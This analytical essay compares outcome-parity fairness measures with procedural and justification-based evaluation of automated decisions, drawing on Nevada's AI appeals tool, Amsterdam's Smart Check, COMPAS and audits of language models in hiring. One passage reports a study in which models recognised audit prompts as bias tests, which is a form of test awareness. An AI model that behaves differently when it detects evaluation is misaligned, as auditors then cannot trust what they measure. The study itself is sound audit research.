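# Procedural fairness and justification as alternatives to outcome parity in evaluating automated decisions

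## Results, process and reasons as three things to evaluate

Outcome parity requires some statistic of a decision system's results, such as the approval rate, to be equal across groups. Most fairness tests for automated decisions are a form of it. Researchers group people by a trait such as race or sex, compare how each group fared, and treat a gap as a warning. A rival view holds that evaluators should also, or instead, examine how the system reached its decisions and the reasons that support them. Courts and tribunals have long faced both kinds of scrutiny, but it is much less clear whether anyone can apply them to thousands of machine-made decisions at once.

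### What counts as an automated decision

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an automated decision system as any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers both fixed rules and generative AI, including systems that only give an officer a score or a summary. It excludes a program that only applies an age limit written into the regulations, because applying the limit takes no judgment. The decisions involved include those about benefits, permits, entry to the country, public-service jobs and whether to open an investigation into someone.

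Statistical scoring is at the simple end of automated decision-making. A lender feeds an applicant's income and debts into a formula and gets back an estimate of the chance of repayment. Often another firm computes the score, which makes it unclear whether that firm or the lender made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this problem in 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. It held that the score itself can count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (Górski 2026, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*).

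Software can also write the whole ruling, including the reasons. Nevada's employment agency bought a Google-run AI tool for appeals over unemployment benefits. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the tool reviews the hearing record, checks state law and produces a ruling that a human referee must sign. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the agency's award entry, stresses that referees keep full authority over the decision. How much they use that authority depends partly on how long they spend reviewing each ruling. An official quoted in Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) put the drafting at two minutes and the referee's check at three to five. A spokesperson later told The Nevada Independent that review could add 10 to 30 minutes. *Wrong answers, faster*,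 a hostile opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, reports that the agency has since put the tool into use.

Private dispute resolution is moving the same way. AAA-ICDR, the American arbitration body, offers an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued on documents alone, and a human arbitrator revises and issues the award. Elsewhere, automated tools sort or review claims. *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) reports that, according to US veterans' affairs staff, an automated review tool makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes delays and denials of care in a programme that uses AI to evaluate requests for medical services. Cohen writes for a campaign group that sued for the records, so the selection deserves some caution. A patient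 whom the programme wrongly refuses has a grievance regardless of how patients of another race or sex fare on average.

### Three objects of evaluation

Someone assessing whether Nevada's tool is fair could examine the distribution of its results, such as how often appeals succeed among men and among women. They could examine the process, including whether claimants knew that software would draft the ruling, whether they had a proper hearing, and whether the referee read the draft before signing. Or they could examine the justification for each ruling, meaning the rule, facts and inferences offered to show that it is right.

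A system can do well on results, process or reasons and badly on another of the three. Nevada's contract required a 90 percent success rate, measured by whether state workers judged the tool's decisions correct. In testing, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to gather information from all the appeal documents; the agency's director says staff have fixed both faults. A ruling can cite the wrong statute and still reach the result the right one would have given, and it would pass if the workers judged only results.

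Process and justification are harder to separate, because giving reasons belongs partly to each. The Australian Law Reform Commission (2015) distinguishes procedural fairness, which concerns how an official decides, from the reasoning behind the decision. On this distinction, whether a claimant received reasons is a question about process, and whether those reasons are sound is a question about justification. Naudts and Vedder, in *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence*, instead treat the duty to give a rational justification as one of several procedural standards, alongside predictability and the consistent application of rules. Their usage is defensible, but it makes it easy for an evaluator to record that reasons were given without reading them.

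### Procedural fairness in law, psychology and machine learning

The phrase "procedural fairness" causes a good deal of confusion because three fields use it for different things.

Lawyers use "process" to mean a set of protections for the person affected by a decision. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) is a classic statement of them. New York City residents sued because human officials had cut off their welfare payments, or were about to, without a prior hearing. The Court held that before ending payments, the state must give timely notice with its reasons and let recipients confront adverse witnesses and argue their case orally to the person deciding. Recipients may bring a lawyer, though the state need not supply one. The person deciding must be impartial, must not have helped make the decision under review, and must state the reasons for the decision and indicate the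 evidence relied on, but need not write a full opinion. The Court weighed the burden on the government against the harm of a wrongful cut-off to an eligible person, who may lose "the very means by which to live" while waiting for a remedy.

Australian law groups similar demands under a hearing rule and a rule against bias, and how much process it requires varies with the case. Canada's directive applies the same idea to automated decisions. The more a decision affects someone's rights and interests, the more procedural fairness the law requires, and at the higher impact levels a human must make the final decision.

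Psychologists use "procedural fairness" to mean whether the people affected by a decision feel that the decider treated them fairly. In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker did the founding work on how people in disputes judge a procedure. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) cites their work, along with later experiments by Kees van den Bos and colleagues, for the view that process is a more reliable basis for judging fairness than the distribution of results. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) systematically reviews studies of how people perceive decisions by algorithms. Perceived fairness matters for trust and for whether people accept a loss, but it can mislead. For example, claimants may be content with a hearing because the official was courteous, even if a court would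 overturn it.

In machine learning, "procedural fairness" usually refers to what happens inside the model. Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues proposed in 2018 to judge a model's process by asking people which input features it may fairly use. Wang, Huang and Yao (2024), in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, look instead at how the model uses its inputs. It should apply similar decision logic to any two similar people, and to similar people from different groups. By this definition, a system treats two near-identical claimants unfairly if it refuses one mainly because of income and the other mainly because of address, even though both get the same answer. *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components* (2023) places its requirements earlier, on the process that generates the data.

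Xiang and Raji (2019), in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, object to the feature-based usage of "procedural fairness". They say that machine-learning researchers have "co-opted" a legal term and given it a "narrow and misguided" meaning. In their account, the legal idea concerns the system around the algorithm, including whether anyone can contest its output and who checked it before use. They are right about the term, because a model with unobjectionable inputs can still be used by an office that never answers appeals. Inspecting the inputs is still worthwhile, since a claimant has good reason to care about both the inputs and the surrounding procedures. The danger is that an agency passes a test of procedural fairness in one sense and advertises the result as if it had passed in the other. A similar narrowing took place in the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores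 American defendants' risk of reoffending. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) points out that the tool's critics and its maker argued about the tool in isolation, although fairness in criminal justice also depends on the procedures around it.

The philosopher John Rawls distinguished cases by whether a standard for the right result exists apart from the procedure. A fair lottery has no such standard, so whoever wins has won fairly. In a trial, the defendant either committed the crime or did not, and even a well-run trial can convict the wrong person. Benefit claims resemble trials because the claimant's income is either above the limit or not. A good process makes the right answer more likely but doesn't guarantee it, so someone still has to check the answer.

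### Justification, explanation and motive

An explanation is an account of what caused a decision, whether or not the cause was a good reason. In Górski's example, a technical tool for explaining AI reports that a credit applicant's age, 55, contributed 40% towards the rejection. Another kind of tool might add that the bank would have approved the same applicant at 50. Both statements could be accurate, and the applicant could use them as evidence of discrimination, but neither gives a reason why a bank should be allowed to reject people for being 55.

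*The Case Against Explainability* (2023) describes a justification as showing why a decision is the right and just one. It quotes the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's observation that a reason normally invokes a rule broader than the case at hand. This makes reasons testable. If income above the limit justifies refusing one claimant, it also justifies refusing the next one with the same income, and an official who grants the second claim has to explain why. The paper treats explanation as part of justification, but it seems better to keep them apart, since a language model can write a sound legal argument for a result that something other than that argument produced.

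Motive is what led a person to decide as they did, including aims and dislikes that they would not admit to. A judge may dislike a claimant on sight and then write a ruling that the law fully supports. Górski separates the two with a distinction from the philosophy of science, placing bias and intuition in the "context of discovery" and reasons drawn from legal sources in the "context of justification". Górski remarks that nobody asks a judge for a record of firing neurons, yet much explainable AI offers something close to it. The idea of motive fits software badly. Xiang and Raji argue that an algorithm cannot possess intent by itself, which makes it awkward to apply the part of US discrimination law that depends on the discriminator's intent. An investigator can ask about the motives of the people who built or bought the system, but the better question about the system itself is whether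 a stated reason is faithful, meaning that it actually led to the decision.

Legal systems often require justification in particular. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) notes that Brazil's constitution makes a judicial decision void if it gives no reasons, and argues that an after-the-fact account of a model's behaviour cannot meet such a duty. The duty requires the chain of official acts that gives an answer legal force. Similarly, Górski argues that a Polish court may follow an expert's opinion but cannot justify its judgment merely by reporting that an expert has decided, and that a bank relying on an outside credit score should meet the same standard. Even people do not always have to give reasons. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) contrasts American judges, who must explain a criminal sentence, with juries, whom nobody can compel to explain why they believed a witness.

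### Equal rates, unequal reasons

Suppose a benefits system decides 100 claims from each of two groups, and that every grant is correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Granted | 40 | 40 |
| Refused because income exceeds the statutory limit, as the file confirms | 60 | 30 |
| Refused for an "inconsistent account" that nothing in the file supports | 0 | 30 |

Thirty people in group B lost a benefit for a stated reason that had no basis in their files. Comparing approval rates does not reveal this, because both groups have a rate of 40%. Carey and Wu (2022) describe the general weakness of such comparisons in *The Fairness Field Guide*. A decider can choose carefully in one group and at random in the other while approving the same share of each.

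A better statistic, the approval rate among eligible claimants, might reveal it. If all 30 were eligible, then group B contained 70 eligible claimants and the system approved 40 of them, or 57%, against 40 out of 40 in group A. But to compute that rate the evaluator must know who was eligible, and the obvious way to find out is to read the files and check whether the refusals were justified, which is an assessment of reasons. This check may also show that fewer than 30 were eligible, because some could also have had too much income, a valid ground for refusal that the system failed to cite.

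Checks on process could miss the problem too, because every claimant may have had notice and a hearing, and the system may never have received group membership as an input. Even a count of grounds, 30 against none, is only another disparity. People in group B might really have given more inconsistent accounts, so settling the question requires reading the files.

The example also works in reverse. Suppose the system grants 40 claims in group A and 20 in group B, and every refusal is based on the income limit and supported by payslips. Each ruling now has a justification, but half as many people in group B get help. Perhaps the limit counts a kind of income that is common in group B and ignores one that is common in group A. Reading individual rulings would not reveal this, but comparing the two groups' approval rates would flag the problem immediately. Naudts and Vedder observe that people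 usually treat safeguards such as stated reasons as necessary for fairness but often insufficient, and this kind of case supports that view.

### Where the two views part

*When Fairness Isn't Statistical* (Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta, 2025) studied Canadian refugee rulings made by human adjudicators and proposed moving from outcome measures towards "legal reasoning and justification structure". It suggested that future datasets include labels marking where and how the text of a ruling justifies its result.

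Whether that is a good trade depends first on what a disparity shows. Barale and colleagues hold that a difference in results is unfair only when legitimate, legally relevant factors cannot explain it. A defender of outcome parity can accept this principle and still ask who should have to produce evidence of those factors, the agency that has the files or the claimant who does not.

Stated reasons may also differ from the real ones. A human referee can decide by instinct and find the law afterwards, and a language model can generate whatever paragraph usually accompanies a refusal. If stated reasons don't reflect what drives the decisions, a dataset of them could show little more than which agencies write well.

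Assessors would also have to agree on how to interpret the file. Barale and colleagues acknowledge that independent annotators often label the same passage of a legal document differently. The invented case is easy because nothing in the file supports the ground. Real files usually contain some support, such as a date that differs by a month between two interviews, and careful people can disagree about whether that makes an account inconsistent.

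## The case for comparing results across groups

Comparing results across groups avoids most disputes about how to interpret a person's file. An evaluator needs a list of decisions, each person's group and, for some measures, a record of the decision each person should have received.

### Four measures of parity

In this example, a lender is deciding whether to approve loans. A is the applicant's group (0 or 1), Ŷ is the decision (1 for approval), and Y is what the lender is trying to predict (1 if the applicant would repay). P means probability, and the vertical bar means "among people with". Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) criticised the first measure below and proposed the next two in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. The last is what Chouldechova (2017) calls "predictive parity" in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*.

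- Demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1). The lender approves the same share of each group.
- Equal opportunity: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1). Among people who would repay, the lender approves the same share of each group.
- Equalized odds: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1), for y = 1 and for y = 0. The lender meets equal opportunity and also approves the same share of each group's future defaulters.
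- Equal predictive value: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 1). Among people the lender approves, the same share of each group repays.

When a system screens for something bad, such as fraud or reoffending, 1 means a flag instead of an approval. The false positive rate is the share of innocent people the system flags.

Anyone who knows the decisions and the groups can check demographic parity. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives this as the reason many legal and professional frameworks use it. American disparate impact law, for example, has a rule of thumb that compares groups' hiring rates. The other measures also require the actual outcome, Y, which is often unknown. A lender, for instance, never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

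### Checking a decider without taking its word

Hardt and colleagues call tests that compare results across groups "oblivious", because they ignore the model's inputs and workings. This is partly a weakness. They prove that two systems can produce identical statistics even though one makes its decisions in a way that people might find much less fair. But outsiders often can't run any other test, since many firms keep their scoring formulas and training data secret. A firm can also describe its methods in flattering terms more easily than it can hide who got loans.

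Parity also changes who bears the burden of poor data. Suppose a lender has thin records on one group and so turns away many applicants in that group who would repay. Equal opportunity requires the lender to lend more freely to that group and absorb some defaults, refuse more good payers in the other group, or collect better data. Hardt and colleagues want to push lenders towards collecting better data.

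Some unfairness is visible only when many decisions are compared. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) asked 14 large language models to act as a hiring manager and decide whether to invite a candidate to a phone screen. Candidates were presented in counterfactual pairs, two profiles with the same education, job history, age and gender, one with a distinctively Black name and the other with a distinctively White one. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, created for about 6,000 real American job postings. It received one profile at a time and could answer only "yes" or "no".

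GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, invited candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than candidates with Black names. It gave both candidates the same answer in about 94% of pairs. In the other 1,396 pairs, it invited only the candidate with the White name 953 times and only the candidate with the Black name 443 times. If names made no difference, the split would have been close to even. Nobody could have found this disparity by reading a single refusal. The model gave no reasons, and anyone asked to defend one of the 953 refusals of a candidate with a Black name could have pointed to a gap in that candidate's experience, even though the candidate with the White name had the same gap. Gao and colleagues compare the result with an earlier field experiment in which human recruiters at 108 large American firms favoured White names by 1.6 points.

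Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results would not remain significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The gender results shifted in a similar way. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models with gender results favoured women, one of them by 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues suspect that the training developers use to shape a model's behaviour first overcorrected and then moved closer to neutrality, but they did not test that explanation, and only one model represents the earlier period. Employers seem able to learn little about a new model from the results for the one it replaces.

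Unlike most outcome tests, a paired audit compares candidates who are identical on paper, so a difference in qualifications can't explain a gap in their results. Real applicants don't come in matched pairs, so an evaluator of a live system has to compare groups whose qualifications may differ.

### Biased labels and past injustice

When records show differences between groups, defenders of parity reply that the records may be wrong, or that the differences may be real but exist only because of earlier injustice.

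Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, describe a case of the first kind. Allegheny County in the United States uses a screening tool to help its child welfare staff. The county's child abuse hotline receives calls about non-white families at a much higher rate than about white families, and the tool's predictions reflect those calls. Reported families then face more scrutiny and more requirements, so they are more likely to fall short of one and appear to confirm the prediction. Equal opportunity, equalized odds and equal predictive value all treat recorded outcomes as the truth, so a tool could pass any of them while reproducing the callers' prejudice. Of these measures, only demographic parity doesn't use the recorded outcomes, so errors in them can't distort it.

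Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, ask when demographic parity is morally required. They distinguish measurement bias, where the data misrepresent people's actual abilities, from "life's bias", where circumstances keep people from developing abilities they could have had. If women's credit histories are worse than men's, lenders may be letting men pay late without recording it, which is measurement bias. Or women may more often be single parents and really find it harder to repay, which is life's bias. The women did not choose what counts against them in either case. This suggests that demographic parity should be required if, and only if, the groups have equal innate potential and the difference between them comes from measurement bias or from *unjust* life's bias.

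Hertweck and colleagues find the rule attractive but reject it on the basis of two invented cases. In one, poverty caused by discrimination forces mothers in one group to live near polluting factories, so their children more often develop a severe disorder before birth. A perfectly accurate test identifies which pregnancies need a therapy that cures the disorder but leaves the child with recurrent migraines. The group that suffered the injustice therefore gets the therapy more often. Equalising the rates would benefit nobody, because it would mean either withholding the therapy from someone who needs it or giving it to someone who doesn't and causing them migraines.

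The other case supports the opposite conclusion. Rescue drones save more people per flight in a crowded city than in its suburbs, so a system that maximises lives saved makes city residents perhaps ten times more likely to survive a flood. One ethnic group lives mostly in the suburbs because its members prefer to, and no injustice produced the difference. It still seems wrong to give that group so little chance of rescue. Hertweck and colleagues admit that this example is weaker, and they would balance parity against the number of lives saved.

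The therapy case seems less relevant to credit and benefits than to medicine, because the people the test turns away are glad of it, while refused claimants usually are not. Still, it shows that establishing an injustice in people's past is not enough to prove that approval rates must match.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most governments to build a system that would pass an outcome test. Its Smart Check model was designed to choose which welfare applications to investigate, a job caseworkers were doing. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, so a wrong flag harms applicants even if they eventually get the money. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). It chose a type of model whose workings people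 can inspect, and left out gender, nationality and age.

The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it decided to equalise the share of all people in each group who were wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that analysed the model, describes a first trial on applications from 2021 and 2022, in which human experts rechecked the flagged cases without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The city measured its caseworkers in the same way and found a different bias. They were more likely to wrongly investigate women and Dutch nationals.

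To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose files had deserved investigation and more to those whose files had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared. The city's *Researchworthiness* page in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register therefore stated that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

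In 2023 the city ran the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than others. The model also flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was about as good as they were at identifying the right people. The city ended the pilot that November and went back to its caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out to the reporters that going back to caseworkers also meant choosing a biased process.

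Smart Check is good evidence for testing results. The city had consulted experts, excluded sensitive inputs and kept people in charge of the final decision, but only counting wrong flags by group revealed the problem. The count also revealed a bias among the caseworkers, whom nobody had previously tested. But the model had passed the same test on older data, so passing is evidently a poor guide to how it will treat next year's applicants. Some of the change between the two tests may be chance, given the size of the pilot. Some may come from the labels, since city staff decided which flags were wrong and the city conceded that such judgments were partly subjective. Outsiders also still had to trust the city. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so officials ran the newsroom's tests themselves and returned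 the totals.

### Why the measures conflict

Whether Smart Check was biased against foreigners depends on the measure. These are the figures Lighthouse Reports gives for the original model, before reweighting:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
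| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on every measure except the last, where flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong. Reweighting narrowed the gap in wrong flags as a share of all applicants but widened the gap in wrong flags as a share of all flags. It also made things worse for full-time parents, a group the city had not considered.

No cleverer model would have escaped this trade-off, short of one that made almost no mistakes. Chouldechova shows that four quantities are tied together within any group:

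FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that has the trait the system is meant to detect. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the trait. FPR is the false positive rate, and FNR is the false negative rate, the share of people with the trait whom the system misses.

The formula follows from counting the people in each category. Suppose a tool predicts reoffending in two groups of 1,000 defendants, with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people will reoffend and the tool correctly flags 400 of them. Those 400 are 80% of everyone it flags, so it flags 500 people in total, 100 of them wrongly. Since 500 people in this group will not reoffend, the false positive rate is 100/500, or 0.20. In the second group the base rate is 0.2. The tool correctly flags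 160 of the 200 reoffenders and flags 200 people in total, 40 of them wrongly. But 800 people in this group will not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 40/800, or 0.05.

A harmless defendant in the first group is four times as likely to be flagged as one in the second, even though a flag is equally reliable in both groups. Raising the share of harmless defendants flagged in the second group to 20%, while still catching 160 reoffenders, would mean flagging 160 harmless people, so half the flags in that group would be wrong.

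Different reoffending rates explain much of the dispute over COMPAS, an American score used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to be rated high risk. The company behind the score replied that a high rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova analysed 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both claims were right. Because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants in the data reoffended within two years, a score with equal predictive value for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

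A single cut-off applied to everyone can produce very different rates for different groups. Suppose a tool scores people as either "high" or "low" and flags everyone with a high score. In every group, 60% of people who score high reoffend, and 20% of people who score low do.

| Per 100 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score, so flagged | 75 | 25 |
| Flagged but will not reoffend | 30 | 10 |
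| Will not reoffend in total | 50 | 70 |
| False positive rate | 60% | 14% |

The score means the same thing in both groups, and the same rule applies to both. Group A has more people with high scores, including many who will never reoffend. Hardt and colleagues would let the cut-off depend on the group to equalise the error rates. Two people with the same score could then get different decisions because of their race, which many critics of discrimination want to forbid.

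Demographic parity similarly conflicts with equalized odds. Bargh and colleagues show that when base rates differ, a system can satisfy both only by choosing at random. In their mortgage example, 33% of experienced workers and 10% of young workers repay on time. A bank that shortlists 30% of good payers and 30% of bad payers in both groups passes both tests, but its selection is no better than chance at identifying who will repay on time.

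Defenders of parity can accept that the mathematics rules out satisfying every measure at once, because it leaves open which measure matters in a given setting. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2023) suggests asking who has an equal claim to the benefit. If everyone who would repay has an equal claim to a loan, the evaluator should compare approval rates only among those people, a measure called equal opportunity. In Amsterdam, people with sound applications had the strongest claim not to be flagged, which suggests comparing false positive rates. The city's chosen measure was only a rough substitute, because a group with fewer sound applications has fewer people to flag wrongly.

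Another reply is that the base rates, which the formula takes as given, may be inaccurate. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, some of the recorded difference in reoffending is a difference in policing, and the conflict is partly a product of bad labels. The conflict remains in practice, since an evaluator rarely knows how much of the difference to discount.

### Equality that helps nobody

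A lender that refuses everyone satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds. This illustrates what philosophers call the levelling-down objection, that equality can be achieved by making the better-off group worse off, and sometimes by making both groups worse off. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* adds that the usual measures count decisions, not their consequences. An approval benefits some people more than others, and a loan that someone cannot repay may leave them poorer than a refusal would have.

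The paper's remedy is to measure the benefit or harm of each decision and then consider aims other than equality. One is to make the worst-off group as well off as possible. Another, from earlier work on machine learning, is to minimise the highest error rate of any group. Both seem better than strict parity wherever equality would leave the disadvantaged group worse off. They also keep most of the usefulness of outcome tests, since an evaluator still has to compare how each group fared.

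### How an audit's design affects its result

All of this assumes that evaluators can measure a disparity reliably. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested that assumption on language models. An earlier study of charitable aid reported that the same models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking applicants side by side. If this pattern held generally, an auditor could get either result by choosing whether to ask for ratings or rankings.

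The study used 12 profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage, and varied only the names. Five recent models rated each application from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision, and ranked applications in sets of four. The models answered 40,726 requests in total. The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

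Being listed first improved a candidate's ranking by 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect. The uncertainty range for the difference includes zero, so list order may not matter more than race or gender. But an auditor who usually listed White candidates first could easily mistake the effect of order for an effect of race.

The models also identified some of the tests. When the four applications were identical except for the names, the models tied them every time and, when asked the purpose of the request, described it as a test of bias in 89% of cases. They did much the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties were not specific to race. When Vohra and Ravikiran hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, the models called it a bias test only 2% of the time.

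Gao and colleagues avoided the problem of order by showing one candidate at a time, and their much larger sample let them detect smaller gaps. The two studies are therefore compatible. Recent models may have slight preferences that a test on 12 profiles per field would miss, and Vohra and Ravikiran say they cannot exclude small effects, especially for rankings in lending and triage.

The researchers' most useful warning comes from a mistake in their own study. When they reworded the instructions, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 standard deviations lower. But the smaller sample for this test had paired Black names with weaker applications. When they compared the same applications under different names, the effect shrank to 0.01.

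## The case for checking which information a system uses and how it weighs it

Some machine-learning researchers inspect a model's decision process, meaning the inputs it receives and the weight it gives each one, because outcome tests ignore these. Unlike most outcome tests, this approach doesn't require evaluators to know who would have repaid a loan or committed another crime.

### Asking people which inputs are fair

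In *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2018) let ordinary people judge each input. They reasoned that people know things about inputs that the data don't record, such as that a defendant chose to commit earlier offences but didn't choose their age. People also have a sense of whether an input can be measured reliably, whether using it invades privacy, and whether it helps cause the outcome. People are much worse at guessing how an input will affect results, so the researchers measured that from the data.

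A model's score is the share of people who approve of all its inputs. If F is the set of inputs, U is everyone surveyed and U_f is the people who consider input f fair, then:

process fairness(F) = |⋂ U_f for all f in F| / |U|

If eight out of ten people approve of using income and eight approve of using postcode, a model that uses both inputs gets a score between 0.6 and 0.8, depending on how many people approve of both. Adding an input can never raise the score.

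The measure has three variants:

- Feature-apriori fairness counts people who approve of an input without being told how it affects results.
- Feature-accuracy fairness uses a different question for inputs that make the model more accurate. It counts people who would approve of the input on that condition.
- Feature-disparity fairness does the same for inputs that widen the gap in error rates between groups. It counts people who would approve of the input even so.

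The team put these questions to 200 American crowd workers for each of two datasets. One dataset held nine facts about defendants scored by COMPAS. The other held 30 facts that New York police officers recorded when they stopped people, which a model could use to predict who was carrying an illegal weapon. For COMPAS, respondents were most comfortable with the current charge and prior offences, less so with juvenile records, and least with age, sex and race. Approval fell sharply when respondents were told that an input would make one group more likely to be wrongly labelled high risk. Very conservative respondents approved of more inputs than very liberal ones did, and the warning about wrong labels changed their answers less.

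The team then trained a model on each of the 512 possible combinations of the nine COMPAS inputs. Models with widely approved inputs were less accurate, partly because age predicts reoffending well but few people want a model to use it. These models also had similar error rates for White and non-White defendants, and the police data showed the same pattern. The error rates were similar because the approved inputs had little correlation with race in these datasets, which the researchers warn won't always be the case.

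A survey seems a weak basis for deciding which inputs are legitimate. The researchers don't claim that crowd workers are the right people to ask, and respondents may approve of using postcode without knowing how segregated a city is. The survey also covers only the model's inputs, and two models with the same inputs can use them very differently.

### Equal approval rates, different weights

Suppose a lender rates each applicant's income and postcode from 0 to 100 and approves anyone whose weighted average is at least 50. For group A, income counts for 80% of the score and postcode for 20%. For group B, the weights are reversed. Each group has 100 applicants, 25 of each type below.

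| Income | Postcode | Score in group A | Score in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 80 | 20 | 68 | 32 |
| 20 | 80 | 32 | 68 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The lender approves 50 people in each group, so it satisfies demographic parity. If people with only a good income repay as often as people with only a good postcode, it also satisfies the other common parity measures. Yet it refuses a person in group B with a good income and a poor postcode, and approves a person in group A with the same income and postcode. A survey asking which inputs are acceptable might not help, because people could approve of using both income and postcode.

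The weights matter even to people who would get the same decision in either group. Someone in group A who raises their income rating by 10 points adds 8 points to their score, while someone in group B adds only 2. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) describes a similar case with two approved borrowers who differ only in their group. Debt counts more heavily against one and income counts more in favour of the other, so they have different incentives.

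### Measuring the difference in weights

In *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and their co-authors designed a measure of this kind of unfairness using feature attributions, which estimate how much each input moved a person's score. In the lending example, the average score is 50. An applicant in group A with an income of 80 and a postcode of 20 gets +24 for income and −6 for postcode, for a total of 68. The same applicant in group B gets +6 for income and −24 for postcode, for a total of 32.

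The measure takes four steps:

1. Pick 50 people at random from one group and find the most similar person in the other group for each. Then do the same starting from the other group, which gives 100 pairs.
2. Compute everyone's attributions. The team mainly used SHAP, a popular method that averages how much the score changes when the model learns an input, given different combinations of the other inputs.
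3. Measure how far apart the two groups' attributions are, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. It is large when attributions are more alike within each group than between groups.
4. Shuffle the group labels many times and count how often chance alone produces a difference at least as large as the real one. This share, the p-value, is the model's score. A score of 0.05 or less is a fail.

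As a formula:

GPF = d(E₁, E₂), where E₁ = {g(f, x) : x in X₁′} and E₂ = {g(f, x) : x in X₂′}

Here f is the model, X₁′ and X₂′ are the matched people from each group, g is the attribution method, and d stands for steps 3 and 4. Comparing whole distributions is important because averages can miss differences between the groups. In the lending example, the average attribution for income is zero in both groups, but individual attributions range from −32 to +32 in group A and only from −8 to +8 in group B.

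The team tested the measure on one synthetic dataset and eight standard ones, including COMPAS, census incomes and German credit records. For each dataset, they trained one neural network on inputs with little correlation to the protected trait and another that clearly favoured the advantaged group. The fair networks scored at least 0.94, except on German credit, where the score was 0.525. The unfair ones scored 0.012 or less.

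This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers confirmed that the second set of networks was unfair by looking at SHAP attributions for the protected trait, which are part of what the measure compares. Another of their experiments is better evidence. They raised the weight on the protected trait by hand in simple logistic regression models, and the score fell steadily on every dataset.

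The score on the German credit dataset was low because the test set had only 200 people, too few to find 100 close pairs. Some pairs therefore contained people who differed, and such people can reasonably get different attributions. When the team searched all 1,000 records for matches, the score rose to 0.708. They recommend having at least 1,000 records to search.

A p-value is also an awkward measure of fairness, because it depends on the number of pairs as well as the size of the difference. The team found that the measure detected unfair networks more reliably with more pairs. An agency could therefore improve its score by comparing fewer people.

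### How a fair process can produce unequal results

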